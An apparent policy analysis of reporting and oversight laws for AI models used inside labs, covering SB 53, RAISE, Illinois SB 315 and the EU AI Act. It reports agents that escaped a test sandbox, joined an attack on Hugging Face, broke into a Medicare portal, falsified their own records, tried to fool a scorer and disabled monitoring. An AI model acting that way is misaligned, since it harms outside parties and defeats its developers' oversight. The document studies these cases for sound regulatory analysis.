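These controls could cover models that a lab uses only internally, which pre-release testing misses. But the milestones give the information to the company's board and an auditor the company hires, and do not require either to pass it to the government. Avani Desai, who runs an auditing firm, asks in *Schellman CEO* (2026) who audits the auditors. Her firm sells this kind of assurance, so she has a commercial interest in stricter rules, but the question is a good one because a lab that chooses and pays its own auditor can also decide what the auditor sees.

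### From "not optional" to a legal duty

Five days after the accord, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days, until about the beginning of February 2027, to recommend how the government should oversee AI.

Its first test came almost immediately, on 8 October, when Anthropic told the State Department that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form during testing, one in May and the rest in August. The department had not processed any of them. Anthropic had discovered the incidents in late September. The Force responded on 9 October that immediate disclosure of incidents was "not optional" for labs (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). Its statement named no penalty for labs that failed to disclose them.

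The May application took 130 to 160 days to reach the State Department, depending on when in the month the model sent it. Perhaps one to two and a half weeks of that came after Anthropic's discovery, so immediate reporting would have shortened the delay only by that much.

Clayton called the Force the "cop on the beat" on 17 October, but it was still only considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The Force's statement had cited a memorandum of understanding with the labs, which suggests that the duty it described depended on the labs' agreement rather than a statute.

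Later that month, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that labs disclose to Washington how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). These disclosures would come closer than anything in the accord's milestones to the information officials would need about internal deployment. Because they would describe the methods that give a lab its lead, officials would have to protect them from rivals and spies.

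The Justice Department set up its own task force in the autumn to coordinate investigations and prosecutions involving AI. According to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), it focuses mainly on misuse by foreign states, criminals and fraudsters. It therefore adds little to what officials know about the labs' models.

Investigators have stronger powers than testers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, can demand documents and written answers and ask a court to enforce the demand. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs. Congressional committees can issue subpoenas, as they do in *AI 2027* after the leak, though the Senate's September inquiry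 began only after the attack on Hugging Face became public.

| Channel | Legal force | What starts it | Covers a model used only inside the lab? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 reporting duty | Binding until January 2025 | A very large training run | Yes |
| CAISI and UK AISI testing | Voluntary | Usually a planned release | Only if the lab offers it |
| June 2026 order | Voluntary | A planned release of a model with strong hacking skills | Only if the lab offers it |
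| Export control order | Binding | Access by foreign nationals | Possibly, if foreign employees use it |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Nothing, as the controls are permanent | Yes, but the milestones require no report to government |
| Super Intelligence Force | Unclear | An incident | Only after something goes wrong |
| FTC and Congress | Binding | An investigation | Yes, if investigators know what to request |

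### Access without understanding

A government that gets a model still needs people who can test it. UK AISI has an annual budget of about £66 million, according to reporter.gr. That is generous for a public testing body, but it has to cover several labs' models and several kinds of danger. By comparison, OpenAI reportedly spent millions of dollars on a single mathematics problem. Testers with less computing power than the lab may fail to draw out an ability that the lab's staff have already seen.

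Testers also need secure facilities. A successful test of a hacking model can produce working attacks on software that nobody has repaired yet, so a careless institute could become a danger. The NSA has the buildings and the cleared staff for this work. Labs should also find it harder to train a model to pass the NSA's benchmarks, because they are classified. But outside scientists cannot check whether those benchmarks measure the right things, and an official without a clearance may get only a summary.

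The findings then have to reach somebody with power over the lab. UK AISI can warn the company, inform British ministers or publish. The ministers can complain to Washington, but they have little direct power over what an American lab runs on its own computers. CAISI is better placed because it is part of the Commerce Department, which administers most American export controls. CAISI could report a worrying result to officials in the same department who have binding powers, although those powers concern who receives a technology and are poorly suited to stopping its owner from using it.

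The case of GPT-5.6 shows that officials can act quickly on what they know, but that their action may cover little. Before the model's release, OpenAI and the administration both considered it about as capable as Mythos. The administration asked OpenAI to limit who could use it, and OpenAI agreed. The limits applied to customers, but less than three weeks later GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack on Hugging Face from inside one of OpenAI's own tests.

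## California's SB 53 and the state laws that followed: reporting on internal use

Washington's arrangements with the labs mostly concern models about to be released to customers, but a California law also covers models that a lab keeps for its own use. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. A year earlier, he had vetoed SB 1047, a stronger bill by the same author, state senator Scott Wiener. SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits and a "kill switch" for shutting models down, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

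### What a lab must file

SB 53 applies to companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. President Biden's 2023 order used the same threshold, which becomes less effective as algorithms improve. Most of the law's duties apply only to large frontier developers, defined as those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escapes control. The framework must cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model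 gets around the company's oversight. According to a committee analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill sets no specific standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they handle these risks. But a developer must follow the framework it publishes.

When a lab makes a new model available to a third party, it must publish a transparency report. A large developer's report must summarise its risk assessments and any outside involvement in them, and it can be part of a system card, as the law firm Goodwin (2025) explains. Anthropic probably had to publish a report when it gave Mythos Preview to the Glasswing partners. OpenAI did not have to publish one for the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face, because it never offered that model to a third party.

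California requires large developers to send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and communicate in writing, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

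| Document | Who files it | When | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Large developers | Yearly review; changes published within 30 days | Anyone |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers | When a third party gets a new model | Anyone |
| Summary on internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on the developer's own reasonable schedule | Cal OES staff who need to know |
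| Incident report | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery | Cal OES, which may pass it on |
| Annual report on incidents | Cal OES | From 1 January 2027 | The Legislature and the governor |

An incident report has four parts: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use. If a developer discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also file reports, so Hugging Face could have filed one, but Cal OES is required to review only those from developers.

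The reporting section, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, lets the state pass incident reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. That provision does not mention the summaries on internal use, so the federal government may never see them, though they are the only routine information California collects about internal models. The public will not see them either, because the state's public records law does not apply to the summaries or the incident reports.

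The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, according to the law firm O'Melveny. That maximum is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company in that category.

### The definition of a critical safety incident

The duty to report depends on what counts as a critical safety incident. SB 53 lists four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, "that results in death or bodily injury";
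- "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury";
- a frontier model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring" of that developer, if this happens "outside the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

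Only the deception clause can apply before someone has suffered harm. An earlier press release from State Senator Wiener's office gave major cyberattacks and loss of model control as examples of what labs would have to report. According to the committee's final analysis (California State Assembly, 2025), late amendments required actual harm for most kinds of reportable incident, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and made the assessments of internal use confidential.

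### Was the attack on Hugging Face reportable?

The three clauses that depend on harm are easy to rule out, because the agents injured nobody and no published estimate puts the damage near $1 billion. The agents did arguably escape OpenAI's control and carry out a cyberattack without human supervision, and the definition of catastrophic risk includes both.

The deception clause is harder to apply. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) finds all of the clause's three conditions uncertain. It was written in July, when the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. In August, Wijk and colleagues found that agents had altered records of their own actions, though the falsifications were small and looked like tests. The agents also aimed to fool the automatic scorer. This evidence makes it more likely that they used deception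 against OpenAI, although a lawyer could still dispute whether a scorer counts as control or monitoring.

The exclusion for evaluations has two readings. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena point out that OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking in a closed environment, not to elicit deception or an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the text better, because the exclusion covers only an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning the deception.

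The remaining condition is that the deception demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest to meet, since the attack did limited damage and fell far short of mass injury or destruction. However, the behaviour only has to reveal such a risk, and need not cause serious harm itself. About 700 agents joined an unauthorised attack on a company, which is at least some evidence that models could do the same to a more dangerous target. By late August, OpenAI would have had a respectable argument that the incident was not reportable, and the state would have had one for the opposite view.

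The state did not make that argument. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. That was 16 days before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports, which contain most of the evidence about deception. In September a spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

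### The Medicare portal

The Medicare intrusion was almost certainly not reportable. The agent injured nobody, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. It got past the security of an Australian government agency, but nothing published suggests that it deceived OpenAI or interfered with the company's monitoring. The deception clause does not cover a model that breaks into someone else's system without trying to hide this from its developer, however serious the intrusion.

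| Clause | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Access to weights | No: no injury | No: no injury |
| Catastrophic harm | No: damage far too small | No: damage far too small |
| Loss of control | No: arguable loss of control, but no injury | No: no injury |
| Deception | Uncertain | Almost certainly not |

### When the clock would have started

The 15-day deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the incident. In the Medicare case, OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August. If SB 53 had covered the breach, a report would have been due on 27 August at the latest, 70 days after the intrusion and two weeks before OpenAI emailed Services Australia. Cal OES would have known before the victim did. SB 53 doesn't require a developer to tell the victim, and it doesn't include foreign governments among the bodies to which Cal OES can send a report.

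For Hugging Face, the starting date depends on whose knowledge counts as the company's and on whether the company must also recognise the event as a critical safety incident.

| What OpenAI's staff knew | Date | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| Agents had used a message board and reached the internet | Late May | Mid-June |
| Agents in a hacking test were using the message board | 27 June | 12 July |
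| Agents had broken into Hugging Face | 20 July | 4 August |

On the last reading, the most natural, the report would have come 14 days after OpenAI told the public about the attack. On the June reading, it would have been due on the second day of the attack. But the June facts qualify only if they already showed deception and a materially higher catastrophic risk, and the staff on call did not think they were serious enough to stop the test. The deadline is therefore later for a developer that fails to recognise the importance of what it has seen.

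A case from October seems to fit the definition better than either intrusion, because the agents interfered directly with their own developer's monitoring. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn off monitoring. If they did so during ordinary work, the exclusion for evaluations would not apply, and the main dispute would be over how much catastrophic risk their behaviour demonstrated.

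### Reports filed and enforcement so far

Cal OES has an online portal for incident reports and summaries, but no lab appears to have announced filing anything there. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The filings are confidential, so the public cannot tell whether labs have filed every summary on time or none at all.

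The annual report may not settle this. It will contain anonymized, aggregated information about incidents that Cal OES has reviewed, and the law does not require it to count the summaries. The law covers so few companies that even a brief description of an incident could identify the lab, which gives Cal OES a reason to reveal very little. Cal OES may also have few incidents to describe if developers decide, as Snow did, that incidents like the one at Hugging Face fall below the threshold.

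The first public allegation under SB 53, made in February 2026, concerned a released model. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI denied breaking the law. The group could make this accusation because both the framework and the model were public. It could not have checked whether OpenAI followed its framework for a model that nobody outside the company knew about.

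After the attack on Hugging Face, Attorney General Rob Bonta used more general powers. He announced an investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of the month, seeking information on cybersecurity incidents and risks involving the company's models (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026)). A subpoena can cover much more than the four items in an incident report.

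On 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that it created a public nuisance and broke a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The Associated Press account does not mention SB 53. It reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the conduct he calls risky. OpenAI replied that it had been open about the incident and that Bonta had singled it out over a problem every major lab has found.

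The suit came 128 days after the attack began. A lawsuit does not itself restrict a model, so time to oversight continues until a court issues an order or the parties settle. Bonta complains in the suit that OpenAI's "lack of transparency" leaves the full extent of its violations unknown. SB 53, which was meant to reduce that problem, was in force throughout the events he describes.

### Three gaps in California and New York

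New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closely follows SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, the state finalised amendments in 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Arnold and Llerena note that RAISE and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, define a critical safety incident exactly as California does, so the Medicare breach would almost certainly not count as one under any of the three laws.

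RAISE gives developers 72 hours to report, instead of the 15 days allowed by SB 53. If it had covered the Medicare breach, New York would have heard by day 58, compared with day 70 in California. Both figures include up to 55 days before OpenAI noticed the breach.

Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in how these laws treat internal deployment. One is unclear scope. A large developer must review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither state defines the word. It could refer to the number of staff using the model, the hours of use, or how far the company relies on the model's output. The research model behind the attack on Hugging Face illustrates the problem. If a company runs hundreds of copies of a model through a hacking test, a regulator could call that extensive internal use, while the company could call it research on an unfinished model.

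New York will know which companies to watch because its RAISE Act requires large developers to register with an office in the Department of Financial Services and renew every two years. California has no such register. New York's register does not list companies' internal models, however. RAISE also applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, and labs may dispute whether that includes a model running on servers in another state for staff in California.

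Another gap arises because the laws require reports on internal models only at intervals, while a lab can change those models every day. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January, then retrains and connects to new tools throughout February. By March it may be able to do far more, but if the company's own criteria treat each change as minor, no new disclosure is due until the next regular summary. If research ran at the pace *AI 2027* imagines for June 2027, about five times the normal rate, labs would make 15 months of ordinary progress in the three months between summaries.

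Kwon and Casper also argue that an internal model may drift from experiment to everyday use without any clear moment for a check. This is probably true of many small changes, but labs can create a moment for one. Anthropic held a 24-hour review before it let its staff use Mythos Preview widely, on 24 February. If it had sent California a summary on 31 March, the state would have learned about the model 35 days after that wider use began and a week before the public did. Under a rule that tied the summary to the review, the state could have known on the first day.

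The third problem is that regulators depend on what the companies tell them. Both states receive summaries, not the underlying test results, and neither law provides a way to check the summaries independently. SB 53 helps indirectly by protecting certain employees who report dangers. The attorney general can also issue subpoenas, but an investigator needs a reason to start looking, and Bonta had one only because the agents had attacked another company.

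### Illinois and outside audits

In 2026 Illinois passed SB 315, the first American law to require outside safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). The audits start in 2028. An auditor who could inspect a lab's records would address the verification problem much more directly than another summary would.

An earlier version of California's SB 53, which CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) preserves, would have required annual audits from 2030. The auditor would have assessed whether a company had substantially followed its own safety protocol, and sent the attorney general a high-level summary within 30 days. The audit would therefore have been only as demanding as the protocol the company had written. Lawmakers removed the requirement before the bill passed.

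The 2028 date may also be too late. In Lifland and Kokotajlo's revised forecast, the progression from automated coding to superintelligence begins in mid-2028. If so, an annual audit might cover a year in which the company's models had changed radically. If progress is slower, Illinois will have time to learn what its auditors can and cannot find.

### What labs could disclose about internal models

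SB 53 requires a summary of a risk assessment but does not specify what the summary must contain. Charnock and colleagues propose a list of questions that labs could answer about the models they use for AI research and other sensitive work. They suggest the list both for public documents and for confidential reports under laws such as SB 53 and RAISE.

| Subject | What the lab would disclose | Cost of disclosure | What SB 53 requires |
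|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to public ones; scores on tests of research and programming; share of computing that goes to internal models | Reveals strategy and unreleased projects; may spur rivals; tests are expensive | Assessment results in public reports, but only for models that third parties get |
| Usage | Tasks; how long models run without human steering; how much of their work people review | Reveals working methods; invites criticism | A summary of any risk assessment, with no set content |
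| Safeguards | Monitoring; attempts to defeat it; scores on tests of misalignment | Could help attackers or a misaligned model evade the safeguards | A general description in the framework |
| Governance | Banned uses; who has access; how the company responds to bad behaviour | Could show spies which staff to approach | A general description in the framework |

The cost in the last row is a modest inference from the list, which includes the approximate number and seniority of people with access.

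Information about computing power may be the most useful of these disclosures. Models can often do more with more computing power, so a sudden large increase in the share a lab gives its internal models may mean that they have become more capable or that the lab is automating more of its research. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that publishing such a shift could push competitors to speed up their own internal research. They suggest that labs publish rounded or indexed figures and give precise ones only to regulators or to third parties bound by confidentiality agreements.

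Charnock and colleagues deal with most of the other drawbacks in the same way. A lab could tell a regulator about a new family of models first and the public a little later. It could publish that a model writes code or generates training data, but tell only a trusted outsider where in training this happens. To limit the burden of testing, labs would report scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever came first. Ninety days is about the same as California's default schedule, but reports after major updates would help capture changes to models between summaries. Confidentiality does not help with embarrassment, because the regulator itself may object if it learns that a model works for days without supervision. They accept that a lab cannot fully avoid this.

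California might have had warning of the tests behind the Hugging Face attack from answers to the questions about safeguards. OpenAI was not monitoring the models' reasoning in those tests, and an official who had read this in June could at least have asked why. But the list covers models that perform sensitive work for the lab, and a prototype that is only taking a test probably does not count. Regulators would need to explicitly add models under evaluation.

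### Why the law asks for so little

Supporters of SB 53 see its modest demands as an advantage while officials are still learning what to regulate. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which early rules may lock in bad policies but waiting may leave the public exposed. SB 53 lets the companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safety practices, and it collects evidence that lawmakers can use later. Some of the report's contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and Cal OES, so it represents people close to the law's implementation in both industry and government.

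California collects summaries and restricts who can read them, which also limits the damage from a leak. Rivals could learn about a training method or a product months before its release from a detailed account of an internal model. An account of weak safeguards would be valuable to hackers, and a state emergency agency may be easier to break into than a leading lab.

Reporting also takes time, often from the same engineers who are trying to contain the problem. Arnold and Llerena want much broader duties but accept this, and would let a company send a simple notice during an emergency and a full account afterwards. They also prefer periodic reports to a rush of assessments before each release. They warn that a duty to report "any" assessment can discourage companies from making one, unless the law sets a minimum for assessments. SB 53 partly guards against this by requiring developers to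 describe their assessments of internal use in a framework and follow that framework, but each developer decides how thorough the assessments are.

Politics also shaped the law. Wiener told KQED that he had worked with Newsom to write a meaningful bill "that he would sign". Newsom had objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest models and could give the public false confidence. Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the attack on Hugging Face. His claim is hard to test, because the attack might have led to the same dispute over definitions.

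These arguments justify confidentiality and a short first report better than they justify the narrow definition of an incident. A four-item report takes a company very little work, so California could require one for many more incidents. Trade secrets are a good reason to keep a file from the public, but a weaker reason to give Cal OES only a summary. At present the state relies much more on trusting companies than on verifying what they report. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, goes further and argues that transparency is not enough by itself. The Carnegie report calls SB 53 a first step and agrees that California needs better means of evaluation and sufficient reporting of serious incidents.

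OpenAI itself asked for a stronger law in August, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company proposed requiring labs to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. Both intrusions appear to meet that description. Required monitoring could also have helped OpenAI notice the Medicare breach sooner. But the passage Engadget quotes does not mention reporting the results to the state, so California would also need to widen its definition of an incident.

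SB 53 allows Cal OES to accept a federal reporting requirement in place of the state's own if it is at least substantially equivalent. The federal requirement does not have to include a report to California. If the Super Intelligence Force makes reporting mandatory and Cal OES accepts that rule, labs could send their incident reports only to the federal government.

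## The European Union's AI Act and models that are never sold

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, does not mention internal deployment, while California's SB 53 explicitly covers its risks. Lawyers can therefore dispute whether the AI Act applies to a model that a company keeps for its own staff. This matters because the European Commission, the EU's executive, can demand documents from a lab, test its models and impose far larger fines than California can.

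### What triggers the duties

The Act treats models and systems separately. A model is the trained network itself, and a system is a model plus the parts that let people use it and let it act, such as an interface and access to files. The European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The 20,000 chips in the earlier example would perform that many operations in under three hours.

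Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it and summarise its training data. If the model poses systemic risk, meaning large-scale danger, the provider must also test it, reduce the risks, protect it from hackers and report serious incidents, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains. These duties began on 2 August 2025.

Under *Article 2*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Act applies to a model when its provider places it on the market, which means making it available on the EU market for the first time. The Act applies to a system when its provider either places it on the market or puts it into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". Article 2 does not mention putting models into service. On a plain reading, internal use can therefore bring a system under the Act but not the model inside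 it.

Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, narrows that difference. When a company builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". But the recital exempts a model from the duties if it is used only in internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

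### The research exemptions

Article 2(6) exempts models and systems built and used only for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions.

A lab might claim that automating AI research is scientific research and therefore exempt. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, thinks this claim would usually fail, because another recital distinguishes science from research aimed at products. He borrows the boundary from EU chemicals law, which treats small experiments under controlled conditions more leniently than work on a product or production process. By analogy, a model that researchers train to be deceptive so they can study deception would be exempt, while a system that makes a lab's chips run more efficiently would not. He admits that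 the comparison is imperfect, since the Large Hadron Collider is pure science on an enormous scale, and a general finding about learning may become the basis of the next product.

The exemptions would apply unevenly to the models of 2026. Proving theorems is science, but the Claude version behind the Riemann proof would lose the Article 2(6) exemption if Anthropic had built it for general use or if its staff also used it to write product code. OpenAI could argue that Article 2(8) covered the prototype that led the attack on Hugging Face, since the company was still testing it. But the agents reached the real internet, so a court might have to decide whether their escape turned a closed test into a real-world one.

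### One model, followed through the text

Suppose a lab trains a model in California and never sells it. On 1 March the lab's Californian staff start using the model as a coding agent, and on 1 April the lab gives access to engineers in its Dublin office.

Article 2(8) exempts the work before March. A system used only in California is not used "in the Union", but Article 2(1)(c) covers foreign providers when people in the EU use a system's output. If the Dublin engineers work with code the agent wrote in March, the Act may already cover the system.

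The case becomes stronger in April because the lab now supplies the system for its own use in Europe, and its Dublin office is arguably a "deployer", the Act's term for anyone who uses a system under their own authority. The lab could reply that the chips are still in California, and Pistillo notes that the meaning of "in the Union" is unsettled.

So far this covers only the system, but the systemic-risk duties apply to the model. To cover the model, the Commission would have to rely on recital 97, and the lab's lawyers would have two good objections.

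One objection is that Article 2(1)(a), which sets the triggers for the Act, covers general-purpose models only when a provider places them on the market, and a recital cannot change an article. Pistillo cites rulings of the EU's top court on this same limit to recitals when he rejects a wider research exemption that another recital seems to offer. He would presumably answer that recital 97 only explains what "placed on the market" means, which recitals may do.

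The other objection is that a coding agent for staff is a purely internal process. This holds only if the agent is not essential to the company's products. Kwon and Casper mention a statement by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI generated roughly 90 per cent of the company's internal code. A lab in that position would struggle to call its agent inessential, although it could argue that the agent helps only with future products and that current products would run without it. The lab could not use this objection if the agent also made decisions that affected European customers' rights.

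The Commission favours covering models that are never sold. According to its *General FAQ*, the duties apply to models used in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. Its 2025 guidelines list use in "internal processes" as an example of placing a model on the market. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025).

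### Which reading is stronger

Pistillo finds the argument from recital 97 persuasive, partly because the Act would otherwise, oddly, cover an internal system built on a weak, specialised model but not one built on the company's most capable general model. Kwon and Casper reach the same conclusion by similar reasoning, so their agreement adds little independent support.

The ordinary meaning of the words supports the narrow reading. Few people would describe a tool that never leaves a company as "on the market". Pistillo concedes that if business use inside the company counted, "placing on the market" and "putting into service" would mean almost the same thing. The EU also had a chance to settle the question when it amended Article 2 in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), but it left the triggers and the research exemptions unchanged.

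The broad reading seems better for a model that European staff use every day. But it gives the Commission little power over a lab that keeps the model and its output away from Dublin. Doing so would make the lab's European engineers somewhat less productive, but the lab may accept that to keep the model secret. An American order can have the same effect. When Washington barred foreign nationals from Mythos and Fable in June 2026, it also barred most of the European employees whose use could have brought those models under the Act's own-use provision.

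### What the Code of Practice adds

The voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the Act, though following it does not create a legal presumption of compliance. Its chapter on safety and security is for providers of models with systemic risk. Signatories to the Code include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, according to Arab48. The Act itself also requires providers to notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk.

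| Duty | When it applies | Does the Commission learn anything before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | Within two weeks of a model's reaching 10<sup>25</sup> training operations, or of the provider's knowing that it will | Yes, that the model exists |
| Safety and security framework | Across the company | Yes, but only general procedures |
| Risk assessment | Throughout the model's life | Not necessarily, as detailed results belong in the model report |
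| Serious-incident report | After an incident at any stage | Yes, if there is an incident |
| Model report | When the model goes on the market | No |

The notification duty could give earlier warning than any other law discussed so far. The same 20,000 chips would reach 10<sup>25</sup> operations after 12 days, so the Commission should hear of the model within 26 days of the start of a 116-day training run. But the duty applies only to models within the Act's scope, so a lab that planned never to release its model could argue that it had nothing to notify.

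The assessment duty covers more of what happens inside the lab. Signatories must reassess a model when its computing power or access to tools changes, and must stop developing or using it if they find the risk unacceptable. They must also consider whether it could automate AI research. However, each company sets its own standard for acceptable risk.

The model report contains much of what outsiders would want to know about internal use. Pistillo quotes passages requiring a company to describe how it has used the model, including to develop or evaluate other models, and how it plans to improve the model over the next six months. He also cites a METR estimate that labs' internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones in February and March 2026. A report submitted at release would therefore often cover two months of internal use that had already happened. A report may never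 have been due for GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI cancelled before release.

Kwon and Casper conclude that for purely internal models, the Commission mainly sees the framework and incident reports. This is hard to reconcile with their broad reading of the Act. If internal use counts as placing a model on the market, the model report should be due when that use begins, which for the imaginary lab would be 1 April at the latest. Their conclusion is accurate about the Code only if regulators and companies take "the market" to mean customers.

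### The powers since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can request documents, evaluate models and demand corrections, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. A panel of 60 independent experts advises the office, which also has a channel for whistleblowers, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

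The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 29 August, 49 days after the attack on Hugging Face began. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. The other covered copyright and training data and went to more than 30 companies. Arab48 gives that number for the safety requests, but Mondaq's more detailed account suggests that the number of companies that received those is not public. A company can face a fine for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, and the office can evaluate the model itself if the answers are insufficient.

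On 6 November the office asked OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them and which had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that companies had been reporting incidents but that the reports did not give an overall picture. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press. Virkkunen also said that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing.

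These exchanges can support both readings. The labs reported incidents during testing, which suggests that they did not think everything before release fell outside the Act, though they may have reported out of caution or because released models were involved. The August questions about monitoring, by contrast, concerned models on the market. By 9 November the Commission had announced no formal investigation, evaluation or fine over the summer's incidents. Virkkunen said that requests for information always come first. The November questions went out 118 days after the attack on Hugging Face, and the time to oversight was still increasing.

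### A company, a model and computers abroad

The Act applies to foreign providers, and a fine based on worldwide turnover gives any lab with European customers a reason to answer the Commission. The Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). That power is strong against products on the market but has little effect on a model that is never sold, because a lab can obey a ban on European sales and keep using the model in California.

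If a model's weights are on servers in California, the Commission also needs the company to provide remote access or a copy before it can evaluate the model. A company that refused could be fined, but only after a dispute over whether the Act covers the model, and the Commission's engineers would still have nothing to test. Washington could also forbid the transfer, as its June export order shows, and the company would then be unable to obey both governments.

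The Commission had to rely on the labs' goodwill until it could enforce the Act. In May 2026 OpenAI offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but four or five meetings with Anthropic had not led to access to Mythos, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Britain's institute had already tested Mythos by then. A Commission spokesman avoided saying whether the Commission had formally requested access to the model.

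The new powers had not visibly changed this by the autumn. Anthropic told Britain that no organisation outside the United States, and so none in Europe, had Mythos 5.1 at that point. There is no public record of European officials testing GPT-6.1 Astra or either lab's unreleased mathematics models. In September the Commission was talking to Anthropic and OpenAI about secure facilities where it could test the most advanced models itself, but it would not say which versions it expected to receive.

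## Employees who speak out: from OpenAI's exit agreements to the warnings of November 2026

If a lab keeps a model for its own use and no law requires it to report a danger, outsiders may learn of that danger only from the lab's employees. OpenAI employees fought to protect their ability to speak out in 2024, and people at both OpenAI and Anthropic did speak out in the autumn of 2026.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

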